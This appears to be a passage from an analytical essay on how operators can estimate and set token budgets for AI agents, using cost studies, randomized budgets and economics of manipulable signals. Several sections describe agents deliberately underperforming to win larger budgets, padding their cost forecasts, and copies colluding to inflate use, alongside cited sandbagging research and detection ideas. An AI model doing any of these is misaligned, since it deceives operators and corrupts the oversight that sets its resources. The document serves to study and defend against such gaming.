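*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested how much a trial run helps with a task the operator hasn't seen before, and measured how the written specification affects cost. It used one model, Kimi K3, on five repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Smékal wrote 12 specifications of each repair and ran each specification 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

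Ten of the specifications followed GitHub's Spec Kit template. One had all eight sections, seven left out one each, and two kept only a few. The eleventh was the raw output of the failing test. The twelfth gave the solution and told the agent to apply it. It was by far the cheapest, so Smékal left it out of the main analysis.

When Smékal cut the full specification down to a bare user story, a few sentences about what the user wants, the cost rose by 29.7% and the agent took 16.4% more steps. The rise in cost ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another. Removing most sections individually made no measurable difference, but removing the concrete examples of correct behaviour increased the number of steps by 7%. None of the cuts clearly affected the share of repairs that succeeded.

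An operator can therefore make an agent need more compute and money by describing the job badly, even though a measurer who knew the job would count the same number of function points however it was described. But a longer specification doesn't always cost less. At low effort, the raw test output cost less than any of the ten structured versions on four of the five tasks.

Reasoning effort affected cost much more than the wording did. The average run cost 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum. On four of the tasks, at least 98% of all runs succeeded, so low-effort runs can't have failed often there. Most of the extra spending at maximum effort probably led to no improvement measurable by the tests.

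For the predictions, Smékal used four tasks to learn how expensive each combination of specification and effort was compared with the others. Smékal then used one run of the fifth task, with the full specification at low effort, to tell whether that task was generally cheap or expensive. This was repeated with each task in turn as the fifth.

| Trial runs of the new task | Cost of the trials | Median prediction error | Multiplier needed to cover 90% of cases |
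| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | 161% | |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 1.8 |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 1.7 |

One run costing 11 cents removed most of the error, and nine more helped only a little. The predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with actual cost, compared with at most 0.39 for agents' own forecasts in the study by Bai and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is rough, but it supports estimating cost by running a small part of the job instead of asking the agent.

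By this multiplier, an operator who estimated from one trial run that a new job would take 20 million tokens would have to allow 38 million to be 90% sure of covering it, which is more than the invoice agent asked for. Much of this error arises because the trial used a different specification or effort level from the run it was used to predict. An operator who tests the exact setup that will do the work should get a more accurate estimate.

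The evidence is still thin, because it comes from five short coding tasks that typically cost 11 cents to $1.16. The estimate of 29.7% has a 90% interval from 5.1% to 58.7%, and the 95% interval just includes zero. Smékal names the small number of tasks and the use of only one model as the main limitations.

A trial run of a short repair usually finishes the repair, which leaves nothing to budget for, so trial runs are most useful for repeated work, such as processing invoices, or for large jobs from which the operator can cut a representative piece. A trial also predicts how much an agent will use rather than how much it needs, so the operator still has to compare results at different budgets.

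### Varying the budget at random

An operator can also learn the curve from real work. Each month, software that the agent can't influence gives 7,500 tokens each to 200 randomly chosen invoices, 12,500 each to another 200, and the usual 10,000 each to the rest. The operator then compares the share of invoices processed correctly in each group.

As in the test for induced demand, the choice has to be random. Otherwise, extra tokens could look harmful because difficult invoices use more tokens and also contain more errors. The limits also have to apply to each invoice separately. If the agent can move tokens between invoices, it can give extra tokens to the ones whose allowance was cut, and the groups will look alike.

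At the rates above, the experiment's smaller allowance would cause about 26 more errors a month, which would cost the company $52, and would save $5 in tokens. The larger allowance would use $5 more in tokens and prevent about $3 worth of errors. Checking the results would cost more than either, since reviewing the 400 invoices in the two groups would cost $400 at $1 of a reviewer's time per invoice. Random budgets are therefore most practical where the checks are automatic, as with software tests, or where someone inspects the work anyway.

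Their main advantage over a trial is that they measure the working agent on current work. If suppliers switch to a longer invoice form, the results will reflect the change within a month, while a trial on last month's sample would not.

### Agents that do worse on purpose

An agent that understands the experiment can do bad work whenever its allowance is cut. Suppose it can process 98% of 2,000 invoices correctly with 10,000 tokens each, and 99% with 15,000. If it deliberately gets only 85% right with 10,000, raising the total from 20 to 30 million tokens seems to add 280 correct invoices, worth $560, for $100. If the agent did its best at both levels, the increase would add only 20, worth $40. The operator would count the correct invoices accurately and still grant the full 30 million tokens.

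Verified results are not fully independent of the agent, since it can change them by deliberately working badly. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) describes the same motive in the ratchet effect, where suppliers hide their low costs from a buyer.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model, and researchers have mostly studied it in safety tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarises earlier work in which leading models underperformed selectively when told to, and some did so without being told. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models with stronger reasoning and better instruction-following were more susceptible to sandbagging.

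An agent's performance can also depend on its incentives. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model answered ordinary data-analysis questions after reading that a high score would count against it. It underperformed on 43% of the questions, and on 96% after further training convinced it that the penalty was real. The researchers set out to create this behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in normal use. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an agent underperforms to get a bigger budget, so it would be a mistake to assume that every poor result after a budget cut is deliberate.

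Deliberate underperformance is difficult to detect. Psychologists catch people who fake memory loss by giving them questions with two possible answers. Someone who doesn't know the answers gets about half right, so a much lower score means that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this on small language models instructed to do badly, but the models tended to favour certain positions in the list of answers instead of avoiding the correct answer. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had another model read 1,000 transcripts of safety tests for signs of deliberate errors. That works only if the reasoning in the transcript reveals the intention, and thezvi doubts that developers can count on this continuing.

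The operator may not need to detect the intention, however, because an agent can hold back but can't exceed its ability. If any agent gets 98% of a fair sample right with 10,000 tokens per invoice, 10,000 tokens are enough for 98%, no matter how badly another agent does with the same amount. The operator should therefore have other agents do the trial runs. Ideally some should come from a different developer, because copies of the working agent might hold back to help it, even though they gain nothing directly from a large budget. The operator should then base the curve on the best verified result at each budget.

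This reply is weaker when the other agents are less capable. If the best of them reaches only 90% with 10,000 tokens, the operator can't tell whether the working agent's 85% is its real limit. Checking which invoices the agent got wrong can help. An agent that is short of tokens should use them all and fail mostly on difficult invoices, such as poor scans. If it fails on easy invoices with tokens left over, it has some other problem, whether or not the failure is deliberate.

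Another reply is to make the trials look just like ordinary work, so that the agent doesn't know when poor results would benefit it. The operator can mix invoices with known answers into the normal flow. Hiding a cut in the allowance is harder, because the agent has to know its allowance to use it well. The operator could vary the allowance all the time, so that getting 7,500 tokens wouldn't reveal a test.

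Even then, the agent may guess that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how they will be graded, and cautions that the absence of observed failures in tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. An agent that suspects every small allowance is a test could deliberately do worse on all of them. It would lose something by doing so if the operator also rewards correct invoices, or gives the work to another agent when the results are poor. The operator can strengthen this deterrent by using each agent's results to set only the other agents' budgets, so that an agent that deliberately works badly loses the reward and gains no tokens.

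## Whether to drop a signal the agent can move or give it less weight

An agent can influence almost every signal of its need, even its verified results if it works badly on purpose. The operator could use only outside measures, such as the invoice count and a specification that a person wrote, or use every signal but give less weight to those the agent can move more easily.

The choice between dropping the agent's forecast and giving it less weight matters because outside measures are often imprecise, and the forecast may reflect things those measures leave out, such as the number of poor scans.

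### Why a weight invites manipulation

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this problem for decisions based on data that people can alter. One of its examples is a search engine that ranks websites partly by their text. The more the ranking depends on the text, the more effort some site owners put into rewriting it, and the less accurately the text indicates how useful a site is.

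Here is a simplified version for the invoice agent. The operator combines two estimates of the tokens it needs:

budget = w × forecast + (1 − w) × outside estimate

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.5, an agent that adds 10 million tokens to its forecast raises its budget by 5 million. Padding also costs the agent something, such as a penalty for inaccurate forecasts or the risk of losing the work to another agent. Suppose this cost rises with the square of the padding. The agent then pads until one more million would cost it as much as it gains, which makes the padding proportional to the weight:

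padding = g × w

Frankel and Kartik call g the agent's gaming ability. An agent with a g of 10 pads its forecast by 10 million tokens if the budget equals the forecast, and by 5 million if the forecast is given a weight of 0.5.

If every agent had the same gaming ability, the operator could work out the padding and subtract it. In Frankel and Kartik's main model, the data become less informative only because agents differ in that ability. When they differ, a forecast of 26 million tokens might come from an agent that needs 20 million and pads by 6 million, or from one that needs 22 million and pads by 4 million.

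### The best weight

Suppose the outside estimate has an error variance of 4 and an honest forecast has an error variance of 1, which means typical errors of 2 million and 1 million tokens. Gaming ability averages 10 and has a variance of 4. The operator knows the average and subtracts the padding it implies. If the errors are independent, the budget's error variance is

w² + 4w⁴ + 4(1 − w)²

The w² term comes from honest mistakes in the forecast, the 4(1 − w)² term from errors in the outside estimate, and the 4w⁴ term from padding the operator can't predict. The last term rises so steeply because the weight affects both how much the agent pads and how much of that padding reaches the budget.

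An operator who forgot about padding would give the forecast a weight of 0.8, because an honest forecast is four times as precise as the outside estimate. The operator would expect an error variance of 0.8 but get 2.44. Dropping the forecast gives a variance of 4. The best weight, about 0.54, gives a variance of 1.48. The typical error is then 1.2 million tokens, compared with 2 million when the forecast is dropped.

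The best weight falls as agents' gaming abilities become more varied:

| Variance of gaming ability | Best weight | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance at a weight of 0.8 | Error variance without the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 1.48 | 2.44 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 2.01 | 7.35 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 2.70 | 41.76 | 4 |

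The best weight approaches zero but never reaches it, because the agent pads the forecast very little when its weight is very small. But once the variance exceeds about 7.8, dropping the forecast works better than leaving its weight at 0.8.

The operator could also set the weight by trial and error. Starting from 0.8, the operator would find the forecasts less accurate than expected and cut the weight to 0.53. The agents would then pad less, the forecasts would look better, and the operator would raise the weight to 0.65. The weight would eventually settle at about 0.61, with an error variance of 1.54.

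This is still above the best weight. Frankel and Kartik show that a decision maker should commit to using the data less than the records seem to justify. In their example, the weight is 1 if the decision maker ignores manipulation, 0.68 if it keeps adjusting, and 0.59 at the optimum. At the optimal weight, the data seem to justify 0.74, so the decision maker has to resist raising it. In the invoice example, resisting lowers the error variance only from 1.54 to 1.48, so most of the benefit comes from allowing for padding at all.

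### A field test in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested a rule of this kind on people. In Nairobi, 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated apps that lenders use to decide who gets a loan, which borrowers can game by changing their habits. The paper cites a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day.

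The experiment had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, participants got the same payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their ordinary behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The response showed how hard that behaviour was to change.
3. In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use looked like that of a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. Chance decided whether a participant faced a standard rule or one adjusted for manipulation, and whether they saw the formula.

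The researchers estimated that outgoing calls were about 14 times as costly to manipulate as outgoing texts. The adjusted rule gave outgoing texts 73% less weight than the standard rule for predicting income did, and outgoing calls only 13% less. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to predict.

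| Condition | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for manipulation (calculated from control weeks) | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). When the formula was hidden, the difference was small and less certain (p = 0.089). The result for income alone could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Showing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%, but showing it and switching to the adjusted rule raised the error by only 9.3%.

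The protection against manipulation made the adjusted rule do slightly worse when nobody had a reason to manipulate. An operator might try to avoid this loss by keeping the weights secret instead. When participants couldn't see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. But an agent that gets a budget every month could gradually infer the weights, much as the fraudster did.

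The experiment supports giving manipulable signals less weight, but it doesn't show how much an operator would gain. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income and intelligence, so neither rule had much predictive accuracy to lose. Participants also had to make calls or send texts to mislead the app, whereas an agent can write a larger number.

The researchers tested dropping signals only in simulations, using the costs they had measured. They limited the standard rule to the half or quarter of behaviours that were hardest to manipulate. This made the rule harder to game, but it also removed useful information and sometimes made the predictions worse. The adjusted rule did better in these simulations. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, but it assumes that people respond as the researchers' model predicts. That model had overestimated the damage to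 the standard rule when the formula was shown, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

### The case for dropping the signal

To choose the best weight, the operator has to know how much the ability to game the signal varies. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that a small error about the cost of manipulation can, in the worst case, make a decision rule almost useless. The result applies to rules that sort people into categories, such as accepted and rejected.

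Such cutoffs are especially easy to exploit. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even after they added a score for accuracy, exaggerating enough to cross the cutoff was the most profitable choice in 28% of cases for agents just below it.

A budget that rises smoothly with the forecast tolerates larger errors in the assumed variance of gaming ability. In the invoice example, a weight of 0.54 is better than dropping the forecast unless that variance exceeds about 33, over eight times the assumed value. An operator who assumes a lower variance has less room for error. If the operator assumes a variance of 1 and chooses a weight of 0.68, but the true variance is 16, the error variance is 4.2 and dropping the forecast would have been slightly better.

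The operator could measure gaming ability much as the researchers did in Kenya, by giving forecasts no weight in some months and a weight of 0.5 in others. Suppose the forecasts of five agents rise by 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 million tokens in the months when they count. Dividing by 0.5 gives gaming abilities of 8, 8, 10, 12 and 12, with a variance of 4. But with only five agents, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 33. With 30 agents, the range would be about 2.5 to 7.2, but few operators have 30 different agents doing the same job.

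An operator who is unsure of the variance can choose the weight that works best in the worst plausible case, as *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposes. If the variance might be anywhere from 1 to 16, that weight is 0.40, and the error variance is at most 2.01. If the true variance is 4, the error variance is 1.71 instead of 1.48. Caution therefore adds little error here, and uncertainty about the variance is a better reason to give the signal a low weight than to drop it.

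Rough measurements may also be good enough. The researchers in Kenya asked 171 people to guess how much participants would change each behaviour, and the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in simulations, a rule based on the guesses was much better than the standard rule at predicting income and about as good at predicting intelligence. In the study's 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues suggest that precise costs may not be essential, as long as the rule avoids the weights most open to manipulation.

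A stronger reason to drop the signal is that the agent may get better at manipulating it after the operator has set the weight, because it might learn from experience or its developer might release a new version. An agent that understands the measurement could also pad its forecasts very little until the operator trusts them, then pad them more.

If every agent's gaming ability doubles while the operator keeps the weight at 0.54 and subtracts the old average, the mean squared error rises from 1.48 to about 11. That is nearly three times the error without the forecast. Most of the increase comes from the change in the average, which the operator had assumed was known.

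This kind of change is more likely when the agents are copies of one model. Copies are probably about equally good at gaming the signal, so the variance in that ability is small and the formula gives the signal a high weight. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, manipulation did not reduce accuracy when everyone was equally good at it and the decision maker knew how good they were.

But the copies may all get better at gaming the signal at once. If the average gaming ability of 100 copies doubles, each gets nearly 3 million tokens too many even at a weight of 0.54, and the total is nearly 300 million too high. If their errors were independent, the total would typically be wrong by only about 12 million. The operator should be able to detect the change, because the average forecast would rise by more than 5 million tokens while the number of invoices stayed the same. But the agents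 may have spent a month's surplus by then.

Manipulating some signals also wastes resources. Padding a forecast uses no extra tokens by itself, but an agent can raise its record of past use only by using more tokens. If past use had a weight of 0.54 and agents responded in the same way, the average agent would waste 5.4 million tokens a month. The operator could subtract that amount from the next estimate but could not recover the tokens. Frankel and Kartik point out that a decision maker who cares about the resources wasted on manipulation should reduce the weight further. It therefore makes sense to drop past use before dropping the forecast.

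Keeping a signal also helps less when the outside estimate is good. If the invoice count and a tested standard per invoice predict the month's tokens to within about 500,000, the best weight on the agent's forecast is 0.17. Including the forecast at that weight reduces the typical error by about 50,000 tokens, or 14 cents at $2.80 per million, which is too little to justify measuring gaming ability. The forecast helps more on a one-off job with a poor outside estimate, but the operator will also have less evidence about how much the agent pads.

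### Making manipulation more costly

Dropping a signal just because someone might have manipulated it can also lead to bad decisions. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. The managers used the prices too little when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none.

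The operator can also make the signal harder to move. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* considers decision makers who can change the cost of manipulation as well as the rule. If the operator doubles the cost of padding, every agent's gaming ability halves, and the variance of that ability falls from 4 to 1. The best weight then rises from 0.54 to 0.68, and the error variance falls from 1.48 to 1.09. One way to raise the cost is to charge agents for the tokens they request, as in Weitzman's scheme. If padding costs the agent nothing, it will pad without limit, and the only safe weight is zero.

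When there are several signals, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the ones easiest to manipulate. The researchers in Kenya measured how hard it is to manipulate calls and texts, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI agents, so the difficulty estimates in this table are rough judgements.

| Signal | Can the agent move it? | Route | Cost to the agent | Check that exposes it |
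| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | Yes, at once | State a larger number | None, unless the operator charges for requests or errors | Ask a separate copy that gains nothing from a large budget |
| Past use | Yes, from the next period | Reread records or repeat checks | Any reward for returning unused tokens | Have other agents do a sample of the same work |
| Subtask count | Yes | Split work more finely, or add checks and helpers | Almost none for splitting, but tokens for extra work | Compare the plan with a human-written list, and test whether the extra subtasks improve results |
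| Requests from other agents | Yes, those it provokes | Send messages that need replies | A few tokens per message | Trace each request to an invoice, and vary the agent's budget at random |
| Outside orders | Only if it can contact outsiders | Encourage orders, or ask suppliers to split their bills | Effort to persuade people, and the risk of complaints | Compare with outsiders it can't contact |
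| Specification size | Only if it influences the text | Add requirements through drafts, questions or earlier work | Very little | Size the job with and without the agent's additions |
| Other agents' cost | Hardly at all on its own | Inflate use together with other agents, or label easy work as difficult | Wasted tokens if the others don't follow, but little for false labels | Add an agent from another developer, and relabel a random sample |
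| Trial run | Only if it or a cooperating copy takes part | Work badly when the budget is small | Any reward for good results, and perhaps the job | Give another developer's agent the same work and budget |
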